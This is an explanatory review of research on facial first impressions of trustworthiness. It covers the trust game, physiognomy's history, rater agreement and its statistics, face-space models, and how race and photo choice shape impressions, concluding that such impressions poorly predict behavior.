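# Facial first impressions of trustworthiness and how poorly they predict behavior

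## What is being judged, and what would count as being right

A facial first impression is a judgment of a stranger's character based only on their face. People form these impressions within a fraction of a second. One trait they judge is trustworthiness, meaning whether the stranger would treat them honestly and fairly. Psychologists began testing judgments of character from photographs in the early twentieth century. Economists later ran experiments in which a wrong judgment costs money.

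One of those experiments took place at the University of Zurich. Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022), in *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, had 131 students play 31 rounds of a game, each with a different stranger. In each round, the student had 12 Swiss francs and saw the stranger's face, with a neutral expression and no hair or earrings visible. The student could keep the money or hand over 10 francs (about 11 dollars). The stranger would then receive three times that sum and could send back all, part or none of it. The students had only their immediate impression of the face to go on. The strangers were real people who had already decided how much they would send back, and one round, drawn at random, paid out for both sides.

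### Consensus, accuracy and reliance

Asking whether this student can read faces combines three questions: whether other students would see the same face the same way, whether her impression is right, and whether it affects what she does with her money. Each question needs different data, and answering one tells us very little about the others.

*Consensus* is the degree to which different people judge the same faces alike. Researchers often measure it by having people rate a set of photographs, say from 1 to 7, and correlating the ratings of every pair of raters. Williams and Garrido (2025) define agreement between raters this way. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1. It is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 when they have no straight-line relationship. Researchers can measure consensus without knowing anything about the people in the photographs.

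*Accuracy* is how closely the judgments match the behavior of the people being judged. To measure it, researchers need a record of that behavior to compare with the ratings. *Perceived trustworthiness* is how trustworthy a person looks to others, usually the average of many ratings of one photograph. *Actual trustworthiness* is how honestly or cooperatively the person behaved on some stated measure, such as the francs sent back.

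*Reliance* is the degree to which people act on the impression. It is hard to measure. If the student sends money to a man and afterwards rates him as trustworthy, she may have trusted him because of his face, or she may have rated him highly to match what she had just done. Jaeger and colleagues dealt with this partly by using the average rating from all the students in place of each student's own. For 75 of the students, they also used software to shift the shape of every face 30% of the way toward a computer-generated face that looked either trustworthy or untrustworthy. The person in the photograph, and the sum that person had decided to return, stayed the same. If the students send more to one version than to the other, the change in appearance caused the difference.

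An invented example with four faces shows how consensus differs from accuracy. Anna, Ben and Carla rate the trustworthiness of each face from 1 to 7, and the last column shows how many of 30 francs the person pictured returned.

| Face | Anna's rating | Ben's rating | Carla's rating | Francs returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 20 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

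Carla rates every face one point lower than the others do, but she orders and spaces the faces exactly as they do, so every pair of raters correlates at 1 and consensus is perfect. To measure accuracy, we multiply the difference between each rating and the rater's own average (2, 1, −1, −2) by the difference between the rated person's return and the average return of 10 francs (−10, 10, 10, −10). The products are −20, 10, −10 and 20. They add up to zero, so the correlation between the ratings and the returns is also zero.

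People can rely entirely on faces even when their impressions don't predict behavior. If Anna sends 10 francs each to A and B, whose faces she likes, she gets 20 back for her 20, and she would have got the same from C and D. Adding a thousand raters who see faces as Anna does would raise everyone's confidence without changing the correlation between their impressions and conduct. But raters can't all be accurate about a face unless they agree to some extent, which may be part of why agreement feels like evidence.

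### Physiognomy

The Swiss pastor Johann Kaspar Lavater popularized physiognomy, the ancient doctrine that character shows in the face, across Europe around 1800. In *Social Attributions from Faces*, Todorov, Olivola and colleagues (2015) agree with him that faces influence everyone daily, whether they notice or not, but reject his central claim that faces reveal character. In their terms, he was right about consensus (people form similar impressions of a face) and reliance (they act on those impressions), but wrong about accuracy (whether the impressions are correct).

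The doctrine had practical consequences. The captain of the *Beagle* nearly turned Charles Darwin away because he thought the shape of Darwin's nose showed a lack of energy and determination. Darwinian Business' *The irresistible sway of first impressions* retells this story from Alexander Todorov's book *Face Value*. Later in the nineteenth century, Cesare Lombroso, the founder of criminal anthropology, claimed to identify criminals by their physical features, and Francis Galton blended photographs of convicts to look for a criminal type. In the early twentieth century, American firms paid consultants to pick employees by hair colour and head shape.

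Academics now widely regard physiognomy as pseudoscience, as Jaeger, Evans and colleagues (2025) note in *Intuitive Thinking is Associated with Stronger Belief in Physiognomy*. They also cite work finding that laypeople who believe in physiognomy tend to favour facial profiling technology. That is one reason for researchers to be careful about claiming even slight accuracy, because someone could use a weak statistical link to justify screening job applicants or suspects. Researchers who defend some accuracy usually claim far less than Lavater did. They speak of a *kernel of truth*, meaning that the impression contains a small amount of real information about character.

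### The trust game

To test even that modest claim, researchers need to know how the people in the photographs behaved. The Zurich experiment measured this with the trust game, which goes back to *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995). Economists like the game because it resembles much of economic life, where, as *Lavish Returns on Cheap Talk* (2007) argues, one side has to act before the other and enforcing a deal is expensive. A customer who pays a builder in advance is in a similar position.

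The player who decides whether to send money is the *trustor*, and the player who decides how much to return is the *trustee*. With the Zurich payoffs, a round goes like this:

1. Trustor and trustee each receive 12 francs.
2. The trustor either keeps all 12 or sends 10.
3. If the trustor sends the 10, the experimenter triples it and gives the trustee 30.
4. The trustee returns any amount from 0 to 30 and keeps the rest.

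If the trustor sends the money and the trustee returns *r* francs, the trustor ends with 2 + *r* francs and the trustee with 42 − *r*. If the trustor sends nothing, both end with 12. So the trustor gains from sending the money only if *r* is above 10, and the trustee gains if *r* is below 30. When *r* is 20, each ends with 22 francs, and when *r* is 0, the trustor ends with 2 and the trustee with 42.

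A trustee who cares only about money returns nothing, since returning money can only make him poorer. A trustor who expects this sends nothing. Both finish with 12 francs and forgo the 20 francs that the tripling would have added to their combined total. A trustee who returns anything must therefore have some motive besides self-interest, which is why *r* can be used to measure actual trustworthiness.

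The game measures trustworthiness only if trustees have no selfish reason to return money. Berg and colleagues designed their version to exclude reputation, contracts and the threat of punishment. The players interacted only once, and EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* describes a double-blind procedure that kept every decision completely anonymous. In Zurich, the trustees played five rounds against anonymous partners and learned nothing between rounds about what those partners had done. They decided how much to return before knowing whether they had received any money. Each trustee's score was the average over the five rounds.

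The game is a clean measure of something fairly narrow, the willingness to share with someone who took a risk. This is related to honesty but not the same, since a trustee who keeps all 30 francs has told no lie and broken no promise. The game also removes the concern for reputation and the possible penalties that keep many people honest in ordinary life, so a person who keeps the money in a laboratory might be a reliable builder. And the trustor sees only a still photograph, with no voice, movement or conversation to judge by.

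The trustor's decision is also imperfect as a measure of what she believes. People may send money because being kind feels good or because they have absorbed a norm of trusting others, two of the motives that Ashraf and colleagues (2006) discuss in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*. A student who thinks a face looks shifty may still send the 10 francs because it seems rude to question a stranger's character. Jaeger and colleagues therefore ran a second study, in which 266 other students sent no money. These students looked at the same people, guessed how much each had returned on average, and earned more for closer guesses.

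### Other measures of conduct

The *prisoner's dilemma* is the other game common in this research. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose they get 20 francs each if both cooperate and 10 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 30 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each player earns 10 francs more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. The game is a flawed measure of trustworthiness because a player may defect out of greed or only out of fear that the other will, a problem the trustee's decision doesn't have.

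*Cheating tests* measure something closer to honesty in the everyday sense. The experimenter pays people according to a score they report themselves, such as the number of puzzles they solved, and can find out who inflated it.

*Criminal and official records* cover conduct with far more at stake than 10 francs, but only conduct that the authorities learned about. Studies that use them may also compare different kinds of photograph. Todorov and colleagues object to studies that compared police mug shots with photographs of students on a campus, or faces from America's Most Wanted with those of Nobel Peace Prize winners. Someone may sort such pictures correctly by recognizing the kind of photograph, without learning anything about the person in it. The same worry applies to any picture that its subject chose in order to make an impression.

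Some researchers check first impressions against the opinions of people who know the person. In *Evidence for a Kernel of Truth in Children's Facial Impressions*, Collova, Jeffery and colleagues had children and adults rate 84 photographs of unfamiliar children. Some raters judged how nice each child looked, and others judged how shy. The researchers correlated the children's ratings with the adults' to measure agreement, then correlated both with questionnaires filled in by the photographed children's parents to measure accuracy. This design measures agreement and accuracy separately on the same faces, but it treats a parent's opinion as the truth.

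These measures may not agree, since someone can be generous with a windfall and still cheat on a test. *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* (Foo, Sutherland and colleagues, 2022), a review that pools many studies, groups financial reciprocity, honesty, criminality, aggressiveness, agreeableness and sexual unfaithfulness under trustworthiness. A claim that faces are "accurate" therefore means little unless it specifies which behavior they are supposed to predict.

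### Scoring the faces and scoring the judges

Researchers must also choose what to count. Foo and colleagues ran two analyses because the studies they collected counted different things.

*Face-level accuracy* is the correlation, across faces, between perceived and actual trustworthiness. Each face contributes one data point, which pairs its average rating with what the person did. *Perceiver-level accuracy* is how much better than chance the people judging do. For example, Anna could be shown the four pairs of faces whose owners returned different sums: A with B, A with C, B with D, and C with D. If she picks the face that looks more trustworthy to her each time (A, A, B and C), she is right twice out of four, which is no better than chance.

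The two scores agree in this example, but they can differ. Averaging over many raters cancels out their individual quirks, so a face-level correlation measures how accurate a crowd's average impression is. The student in Zurich has only her own impression. The form of the task also matters. *Men's Sexual Faithfulness Judgments May Contain a Kernel of Truth* used two tasks, one in which men chose the more faithful of two women and one in which men rated women singly. A forced choice guarantees that one of the two women is the right answer, but someone judging a stranger at the door has no such guarantee.

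Perceiver-level scores also make it easy to overestimate how much evidence a study contains. The 56 Zurich students who saw unaltered photographs made 1,736 decisions, but all were about the same 31 people. If the better-looking people in a small set happen to be the generous ones, every judge who shares the common taste in faces will appear skilled. Correcting this mistake requires more faces, because adding judges only makes it look more certain.

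Judges' accuracy is usually compared with chance. Todorov and colleagues consider this a weak benchmark, because people outside a laboratory usually know something about the *base rate*, the share of people in a group who behave in a given way. Suppose nine trustees in ten return more than they received from the trustor. A player who trusts everyone without looking at a photograph is right 90% of the time, so a player who studies each face and is right 70% of the time beats chance but would have done better by ignoring the faces. Jaeger and colleagues included this comparison in their experiment by setting their students' earnings against those of three imaginary players who ignore the faces: one sends money at random, one always sends it, and one never does.

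## Rating experiments: how fast people judge and how far they agree

In *First impressions*, Willis and Todorov (2006) tested how little time people need to form an impression of a face. They ran five experiments, one each on attractiveness, likeability, trustworthiness, competence and aggressiveness. Participants saw unfamiliar faces for 100, 500 or 1,000 milliseconds, and Willis and Todorov compared their judgments with judgments made without a time limit.

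Judgments of faces made after 100 milliseconds correlated highly with those made without a time limit, and longer exposure did not significantly raise the correlation for trustworthiness or any of the other four traits. When exposure increased from 100 to 500 milliseconds, judgments became more negative, and people answered faster and more confidently. From 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, judgments and response times hardly changed, but confidence kept rising for some traits. Willis and Todorov suggest that additional time may simply boost confidence. However, longer exposure also made impressions more differentiated, meaning that judgments of different traits were less closely tied to a single overall evaluation.

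The correlation may still have risen a little, even though any increase wasn't statistically significant. The experiments also used other people's unhurried judgments as the standard of comparison, so they measured agreement, not accuracy.

Later experiments showed faces for even less time. *Are Rich People Perceived as More Trustworthy?* cites evidence that people can judge a stranger's trustworthiness from a glance of about 33 milliseconds. This probably means only that people begin to tell trustworthy-looking faces from untrustworthy-looking ones at that point, not that their judgments match those they would make with more time. People may also form these impressions without being asked. Sutherland and Young (2022), in *Understanding trait impressions from faces*, describe experiments in which participants saw faces flashed in rapid succession. Their brains responded to changes in how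 trustworthy the faces looked, though nobody had told them to judge trustworthiness.

### Two meanings of agreement

Psychologists have reported since the 1920s that people agree strongly when they judge faces. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* (Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie, 2018) describes an early study by Cleeton and Knight, who wanted to discourage businesses from choosing staff by the shape of their heads. They had close associates and casual observers rate members of fraternities and sororities for traits such as leadership and frankness. The members' head measurements were unrelated to the ratings, but the two groups of observers agreed very well with each other.

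Most modern studies cite Cronbach's alpha as evidence that raters agree strongly. Psychologists developed alpha to check the reliability of tests, and face researchers apply it with raters in place of test questions. Kramer and colleagues object that this makes it a misleading measure of agreement. Alpha rises as raters are added, just as it does when a test is lengthened, even if any two raters agree no better than before.

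The Spearman-Brown formula shows how much of a high alpha can come from the size of the panel. Treat each rating as the sum of a part that all raters share and a part private to the rater, and scale the ratings so that their variance (the usual measure of how widely numbers spread) is 1. If two raters correlate at *c* on average, the shared part has a variance of *c* and the private part has a variance of 1 − *c*. Averaging over *k* raters leaves the shared part as it was. The private parts point in different directions and largely cancel, so their variance shrinks to (1 − *c*)/*k*. The reliability of the average is the shared fraction of what remains:

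reliability = *c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)/*k*) = *kc* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)

This is also the correlation to expect between the panel's average ratings and those of a second panel of the same size. If two raters correlate at .25 and a researcher averages the ratings of 30 of them, the private variance shrinks from .75 to .025, and the expected correlation is .25 divided by .275, or about .91. The table gives the result for other panels, including raters who barely agree.

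| Raters averaged | Reliability if two raters correlate at .25 | Reliability if two raters correlate at .05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .25 | .05 |
| 10 | .77 | .34 |
| 30 | .91 | .61 |
| 100 | .97 | .84 |
| 200 | .99 | .91 |

Two hundred people with almost nothing in common can produce an average as reliable as that of 30 people who agree moderately.

Suppose two people whose ratings correlate at .25 see the same two faces and each choose the one that looks more trustworthy. If ratings follow a bell curve, they will pick the same face about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Two panels of 30 such people, each choosing the face with the higher average rating, will pick the same face about 86% of the time. Panels can therefore agree closely about who looks trustworthy even though individuals often disagree.

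Alpha also ignores whether some raters give higher or lower scores overall, as when Carla, in the invented example, scored every face one point lower. This does no harm if a researcher only wants to rank the faces, but it matters if Carla has to decide whether someone looks trustworthy enough to lend money to.

Raters also don't fully agree with themselves, which limits how well others can agree with them. If Ben gives a face 6 today and 4 next week, nobody else can match him both times. Researchers therefore ask raters to judge the same faces twice, so they can separate *private taste* (judgments a rater repeats but others don't share) from noise (judgments he doesn't repeat). Johannes Hönekopp used this method for attractiveness, and Kramer and colleagues cite his demonstration that shared and private taste can contribute equally to ratings even when alpha is .95.

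Kramer and colleagues extended the comparison to other traits. Ten students per trait rated 200 photographs of actors, singers and other celebrities, half of them famous only abroad and so unfamiliar to the raters. For trustworthiness, private taste and shared taste explained similar amounts of the variance in ratings. Knowing the celebrity made no apparent difference to how well raters agreed. Because each trait had only ten raters, and nearly all were young white women at one university, the finding that the two kinds of taste mattered about equally is more reliable than any exact figure.

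### How much lies in the face

Hehman, Sutherland and colleagues (2017), in *The Unique Contributions of Perceiver and Target Characteristics in Person Perception*, had far more data: about 700,000 ratings of some 3,000 images by around 7,000 people. They split each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + face + rater + combination of face and rater + noise

The *face* part is how much higher or lower raters in general score this face than the others. The *rater* part is Carla's tendency to give every face low scores. The *combination* is Carla's particular reaction to this face, for instance because it reminds her of an uncle. Each part's size is its share of the total variance.

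For trustworthiness and related traits such as warmth and friendliness, the face accounted for 23.4% of the variance in ratings and the rater for 19.5%. Most people had rated each face only once, so the other 57% included both noise and the effect of pairing a particular rater with a particular face. To separate the two, Hehman and colleagues had 211 new participants rate 50 faces twice. The pairing accounted for 32.1% of the variance in their ratings of trustworthiness and friendliness. These percentages come from different samples and can't be added up, but the face alone did not account for most of the variance in either sample. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* reports a similar balance, with shared and idiosyncratic contributions of about the same size for trustworthiness.

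The larger sample also gives a rough check on the .25 used above. Raters' average ratings don't affect the correlation between them, so it depends on the face's share of the variance left after removing the rater's part. That share is 23.4 out of 80.5, or about .29.

These shares depend on which faces the researcher chose. Raters have something obvious to agree about when a set mixes smiling and scowling people. The 23.4% came from a very mixed collection, including politicians, mugshots and Facebook profiles, whereas the 50 faces in the follow-up all had neutral expressions. In a separate analysis of computer-generated faces, the rater's share was 26.2% when the faces were neutral and 17.1% when they looked clearly happy or angry. Many laboratory studies use neutral photographs to keep expression from interfering, so they study the kind of face for which the rater's share is largest.

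People have some sense of which trait ratings depend most on the face being judged. Hehman and colleagues asked another 132 people how easy it would be to tell each trait from a face. The traits they thought easier to tell tended to have a larger face share (a correlation of .62).

### Where individual differences come from

Two people may judge the same face differently because of their genes, the home they grew up in, or what each has experienced since. Sutherland, Burton and colleagues (2020) used twins to separate these influences in *Individual differences in trust evaluations are shaped mostly by environments, not genes*. According to the University of Aberdeen's *Once bitten, twice shy......twins study sheds light on trust*, 1,264 twins rated faces for trustworthiness, attractiveness and dominance.

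The logic of a twin study is simple in outline. Identical twins share all their genes, fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, and both kinds usually grow up in one home. If genes matter, identical twins should resemble each other more than fraternal twins do. The textbook version works from two correlations, one between identical twins (*I*) and one between fraternal twins (*F*):

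- genes: 2(*I* − *F*)
- shared environment: 2*F* − *I*
- personal environment, plus noise: 1 − *I*

Suppose the correlation is .30 for identical twins and .15 for fraternal twins. Genes would then account for 30% of the differences between people, the shared home for none, and personal environment and noise for 70%. If both correlations were .30, the shared home would account for the 30% and genes for none.

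Sutherland and colleagues found that personal experience explained most of the differences between people's impressions of trustworthiness, with genes and shared environment playing a much smaller part. Even identical twins brought up together can therefore differ a good deal over who looks trustworthy. By contrast, differences in the ability to recognize faces are mostly genetic. Differences in trustworthiness impressions also did not simply follow differences in the same people's impressions of dominance or attractiveness.

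Twin studies count measurement noise as part of personal environment, so a careless test would make twins look different and seem to show that experience matters. Sutherland and colleagues guarded against this by developing a more sensitive test and showing that the individual differences were stable. Cook and Over (2020), in *A learning model can explain both shared and idiosyncratic first impressions*, read the twin data as evidence that people learn their idiosyncratic impressions from direct dealings with others. They point to laboratory work in which social experience changed how trustworthy faces looked afterwards. This explanation is plausible, and it would account for why a person once cheated by a man with heavy eyebrows might go on distrusting people who have them, but a twin study can't identify which experiences shaped someone's impressions.

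### Regions and ages

Experience also differs between countries, so a person in Lagos and a person in Oslo might disagree about faces more than two people in Oslo would. Jones, DeBruine and colleagues (2021) collected ratings that can test this from 117 laboratories around the world. In *Little Between-Region and Between-Country Variance When People Form Impressions of Others*, Hester, Xie and Hehman (2021) split the variance in those ratings as Hehman and colleagues had done, adding parts for country and world region. The data came from 11,481 people in 45 countries, who each rated 120 neutral faces twice on one of 13 traits, including trustworthiness.

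| Source of variance, averaged over 13 traits | Share |
|---|---|
| Rater | 29.1% |
| Combination of face and rater | 15.6% |
| Face | 10.0% |
| Country and region, alone or combined with the face | 3.2% |

The rest of the variance is noise. Country and region together accounted for at most 5% of the variance in any trait, and grouping people by language instead made no difference. Before repeating the analysis on a second dataset from 41 countries, Hester and colleagues predicted that country and region would account for no more than 8% of the variance, and the average was 4.4%.

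The 3.2% for countries should be judged against the face's share, which was also small at 10.0%. Of the 3.2%, 1.1 points came from people in different countries or regions rating particular faces differently, and the rest from people in some places giving higher ratings overall. People within one country therefore share 11.1 points of variance about the faces (10.0 plus 1.1), and nine-tenths of that is common to the whole sample. So average ratings from different countries should look much alike, even though two people in the same country often disagree.

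Jones and colleagues themselves stressed that the way traits group together varied between regions. They were testing a model in which two basic dimensions, roughly trustworthiness and dominance, underlie all impressions of faces. Hester and colleagues see no contradiction, because how people rate a face on one trait is a different question from which traits they treat as belonging together.

Most participants were young, averaging about 23, and many were students. Only 520 came from Africa, compared with 3,312 from the United States and Canada. Students in different countries also watch many of the same films, which might teach them the same stereotypes. Kramer and colleagues cite a study that slightly eases this concern. In it, Americans and the Tsimane, an isolated people of the Bolivian Amazon, rated each other's faces and agreed fairly well on warmth, attractiveness and dominance. Fiala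 and colleagues, in *Self-reported social media use does not affect cross-cultural consensus in first impressions*, also found good agreement between populations, especially on attractiveness and trustworthiness, with more variation on dominance.

In experiments by Cogsdill and colleagues, which Kramer and colleagues summarize, children aged 3 to 10 agreed significantly with adults on trustworthiness, dominance and competence, whether the faces belonged to adults or to other children. Pandeirada, Fernandes and colleagues (2022) add in *Can I Trust This Person?* that judgments of trustworthiness develop earlier than other judgments. Early agreement is sometimes taken as a sign that the impression is innate, but it's weak evidence because a three-year-old has already spent three years watching faces and hearing stories that link looks to character, such as those about witches. A group of children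 and a group of adults can also agree well on average even if individual children and adults see a face differently, because averaging cancels out individual differences, as it does between two panels of 30 raters.

### From agreement to accuracy

None of these experiments measured how the people in the photographs behaved. The raters may not even have been judging honesty. Sutherland and Young note that researchers often let raters decide what "trustworthy" means, and that many may take it to mean friendly or approachable. When Lin and colleagues told raters that a trustworthy person is someone who can be relied on to be honest and truthful, the ratings did not relate strongly to how warm the faces looked. Raters who agree closely on who looks "trustworthy" could therefore be agreeing on who looks friendly.

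The degree of agreement affects how accurate one person can be compared with a panel. Suppose that the shared part of the impression correlates at .20 with some measure of honesty, and that private tastes are unrelated to honesty. A single rater's correlation with honesty is then .20 multiplied by the square root of the correlation between two raters. If two raters correlate at .25, the square root is .5, and the single rater reaches only .10. The average of 30 raters has a reliability of .91, whose square root is about .95, so it reaches .19. A study that averages its raters would therefore report nearly twice the accuracy of a typical single rater.

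The assumption about private tastes may be wrong. Someone who has dealt with many builders may have learned something real about the faces of builders in her town, and averaging her ratings with those of 29 other people would hide it. Ratings alone can't show whether she has, or whether the invented .20 should be zero or negative.

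## Face models and photographs: what makes a face look trustworthy

Raters partly agree about which faces look trustworthy, so something in the faces must be influencing their judgments. In *The functional basis of face evaluation*, Oosterhof and Todorov (2008) collected ratings of many faces and calculated which changes in a face go with a higher rating. This approach, which researchers call data-driven, starts from the ratings instead of testing a guess about one feature, such as the eyebrows.

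### From written descriptions to two dimensions

Oosterhof and Todorov first needed to know which traits people see in a face without prompting. They showed 55 students photographs from a set of 66 amateur actors, all with neutral expressions and gray T-shirts, and asked them to write whatever came to mind. The students wrote 1,134 remarks, from "aggressive" to "hates sports", and 14 traits covered 68% of them. The researchers added dominance to the list and had another 327 people rate the faces, with a separate group for each trait. They then dropped two traits on which raters hardly agreed, which left 13 average ratings for every face.

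Many of these ratings are strongly correlated. Trustworthiness and attractiveness, for example, correlated at .79. *Principal components analysis* condenses such overlapping measurements. It finds the weighted sum of the ratings that varies most from face to face, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

If ratings of trustworthiness and attractiveness are each scaled to a variance of 1, their total variance is 2. When the ratings correlate at *r*, a component that adds them has a variance of 1 + *r*, and a component that subtracts one from the other has a variance of 1 − *r*. With *r* at .79, the sum accounts for 1.79 of the 2, or about 90%, so a single number per face could replace the two ratings with little loss.

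Across all 13 traits, the largest component accounted for 63.3% of the variance. It rose with every favourable trait and fell with every unfavourable one, so Oosterhof and Todorov called it *valence*, meaning how good or bad the overall impression is. The second component, which they called *dominance*, accounted for another 18.3% and rose mainly with dominance, aggressiveness and confidence. Each of the other components accounted for less than 6%.

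They then recalculated the components from the other 11 traits, leaving out trustworthiness and dominance. Trustworthiness still correlated at .92 with the valence component, and dominance at .87 with the dominance component. Judgments of how trustworthy a face looks are therefore nearly the same as general evaluations of it, which adds to the doubt about whether raters are judging honesty specifically.

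The two dimensions describe average ratings, and one person's impressions may not fit them as well. *A data-driven study of Chinese participants' social judgments of Chinese faces* reports that other studies have sometimes found another dimension, youthful attractiveness. Oosterhof and Todorov expect their model to work best when people judge faces with no particular purpose in mind. Voters, by contrast, seem to go by how competent a candidate looks.

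### A direction in face space

Photographs of actors can't show which features produce the impression, because any two actors differ in many ways. Oosterhof and Todorov therefore used a computer model built from laser scans of real heads. The model describes the shape of a face with 50 numbers, so every face is a point in a 50-dimensional "face space". Changing any one of the numbers alters the whole face slightly. They generated 300 random faces, with the software set to produce white faces with neutral expressions. Then 29 students rated the faces for trustworthiness from 1 to 9, and 25 rated them for dominance.

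Oosterhof and Todorov then found the direction in this 50-number space along which the average rating rises fastest. As a simpler example, suppose two numbers described a face, and the rating rose by 0.3 points for each unit added to the first and fell by 0.4 points for each unit added to the second. The rating would rise fastest if the first number increased by 0.6 for every 0.8 the second decreased, gaining 0.5 points per unit of distance. Moving a face forward or backward along the direction they found makes it look more or less trustworthy.

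Oosterhof and Todorov tested the direction on faces that had not been used to find it, making seven versions of each. New raters' judgments of trustworthiness broadly followed the model's predictions. The raters noticed differences more readily among untrustworthy-looking faces than among trustworthy-looking ones.

However, the direction reflects the pooled ratings of 29 students, and a single student's direction might have been rather different. The ratings had an alpha of .81, which by the Spearman-Brown formula implies that two students' ratings correlated at only about .13 on average, compared with about .32 for dominance.

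To see what the direction consisted of, Oosterhof and Todorov exaggerated it in eight faces, moving each 4 and then 8 standard deviations both ways, far beyond the range of ordinary faces. They asked 19 adults in a shopping mall whether each face looked neutral or showed one of six emotions. The unaltered faces looked neutral. Faces moved 4 or 8 standard deviations toward trustworthy looked happy, and faces moved 8 toward untrustworthy looked angry.

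The students had rated only neutral faces, but small differences in shape that resemble a smile or a scowl had apparently guided their ratings. Faces shifted 4 standard deviations toward untrustworthy still looked neutral to most people, so the resemblance in an ordinary face is probably too faint for anyone to name. People use expressions to guess what someone is about to do, and they do the same when a face at rest merely resembles an expression, which Oosterhof and Todorov call *overgeneralization*.

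Exaggerating dominance made faces look more masculine and mature, but barely changed how happy or angry they looked. This contrast with trustworthiness comes partly from the method. Oosterhof and Todorov had rotated the dominance direction by 28 degrees to make it independent of trustworthiness, which they acknowledge seems to have removed some resemblance to anger.

They argue that if people mistake a trace of an expression for a lasting disposition, there is no reason to expect their judgments to be accurate. That is a good reason for doubt, but people with naturally cheerful-looking faces might still be more honest for some other reason.

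### Which features matter most

Faces that look as if they are smiling may also be more attractive or more feminine, and raters could be responding to any of these. Jaeger and Jones (2021), in *Which Facial Features Are Central in Impression Formation?*, tested 28 features together on 597 photographs of Black, white, Asian and Latino people, all with neutral expressions. The features included ratings, such as how happy or babyfaced a person looked, and measurements, such as the shape of the nose.

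The researchers used each class of features to predict the average ratings, and always tested the predictions on faces not used to fit the model. This guards against *overfitting*, where a model fits chance patterns in one set of faces and then predicts poorly for others.

| Class of features, used alone | Variance explained in trustworthiness | Variance explained in dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to six emotional expressions | 52.7% | 41.8% |
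| Attractiveness | 36.5% | 3.3% |
| Gender, race and age | 12.2% | 37.1% |
| Babyfacedness | 10.0% | 15.4% |
| Unusualness of the face | 7.1% | 6.8% |
| Facial width-to-height ratio | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| Other measured features | 2.8% | 26.5% |

The percentages for trustworthiness add up to more than 100 because the classes overlap. When Jaeger and Jones put all 28 features into one model, it explained 67% of the variance in trustworthiness ratings. Resemblance to a happy expression was the strongest predictor, followed by attractiveness. Being Asian, being female and not resembling an angry expression also raised the predicted rating.

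These differences are small in absolute terms. A model that uses only the width-to-height ratio explains almost none of the variation in faces' average trustworthiness ratings, so its error of about 0.41 points on a 7-point scale is roughly how far a typical face lies from the overall average. The full model reduces the error to 0.23 points.

The comparison may also favour rated features over measured ones. Each participant rated ten faces on every dimension, so someone who liked a face could have rated it as happier, more attractive and more trustworthy, but liking it would not change its physical measurements. Measured features did help to predict dominance, however, so the method can detect their influence when they matter. Oosterhof and Todorov also found the link between expressions and trustworthiness when different people judged trustworthiness and emotion.

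### The race of the face

Oosterhof and Todorov generated only white faces to keep racial stereotypes out of the ratings. In *Race Distorts How Faces Seem (Un)trustworthy*, Klein, Lakshmi and colleagues (2026) built separate models for white, Black and East Asian faces. In two studies, 405 and 436 people rated computer-made faces, and the researchers used the resulting models to make new male faces look more or less trustworthy. Another 194 and 513 people then judged the expressions of those faces.

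White faces that seemed untrustworthy looked angry, as in the earlier work. Black faces that seemed untrustworthy looked afraid and surprised, and East Asian ones seemed to express several negative emotions. Researchers therefore can't assume that looking angry makes a face seem untrustworthy when the face isn't white. Between 64% and 72% of the participants in each group were white, so Black or East Asian raters might produce different models.

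How trustworthy a face looks also depends on the rater's attitudes. In *Racial Prejudice Affects Representations of Facial Trustworthiness*, Hutchings and colleagues (2024) modeled what made a face look trustworthy to each of several hundred American college students. The more prejudiced students were against Black people, or the less contact they had with other groups, the more they treated typically white features as signs of trustworthiness. A person's honesty doesn't depend on the viewer's prejudices, so we can't learn anything about the person from that part of the impression.

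### One person, many photographs

Most studies of first impressions use one photograph per person and treat the rating as a fact about the person. Jenkins, White and colleagues (2011) challenged this assumption in *Variability in photos of the same face*. They asked 20 British students to sort 40 photographs of two Dutch celebrities by person. The students didn't know the celebrities or how many people to expect. None sorted the photographs correctly into two piles, and the median number of piles was between seven and eight. Dutch participants who knew the celebrities sorted the same photographs almost perfectly.

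In another experiment, 40 British students looked at 20 photographs of each of 20 unfamiliar Dutch celebrities and said whether each picture was attractive. For any two celebrities, Jenkins and colleagues could find photographs that made either one look more attractive than the other. They didn't test trustworthiness, though they expected that other judgments might behave the same way.

Studies suggest that different photographs of the same person can create different first impressions. Todorov and Porter (2014) found in *Misleading first impressions* that, for a variety of social judgments, impressions varied about as much between pictures of one person as between pictures of different people, or more. People also preferred different pictures of the same person for a dating site and for a political campaign, and the choice of picture shifted impressions even when viewers saw each picture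 for only 40 milliseconds. In Study 1 of *Accuracy and Consensus in Judgments of Trustworthiness From Faces* (Rule and colleagues, 2013), the type of photograph significantly affected whether a person looked trustworthy.

Ratings of trustworthiness may depend more on the photograph than ratings of attractiveness do. Gogan, Beaudry and Oldmeadow (2021), in *Within-Person Variability in First Impressions From Faces*, had 95 people rate 20 photographs of each of 17 individuals. Across photographs of the same person, trustworthiness ratings tended to vary most, dominance ratings less, and attractiveness ratings least. If that holds generally, the experiment by Jenkins and colleagues, which used attractiveness, tested the trait least likely to show this variation. Some of the extra variation in trustworthiness ratings could be noise, however, because people may rate that trait less consistently.

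Whether impressions of faces vary more between pictures of one person or between people depends on the pictures. In *Trait evaluations of faces and voices*, Lavan, Mileva and colleagues (2021) compared several sets of stimuli and found that impressions of voices consistently varied more between recordings of one person than between people, but impressions of faces did so only occasionally. Association for Psychological Science's *Measuring Our Changing First Impressions* describes a study that varied expression and camera angle, using the Karolinska collection of faces, and found more variation between pictures of the same person than between people. Oosterhof and Todorov had taken their 66 actors from the same collection, but used only pictures with a neutral expression and a direct gaze.

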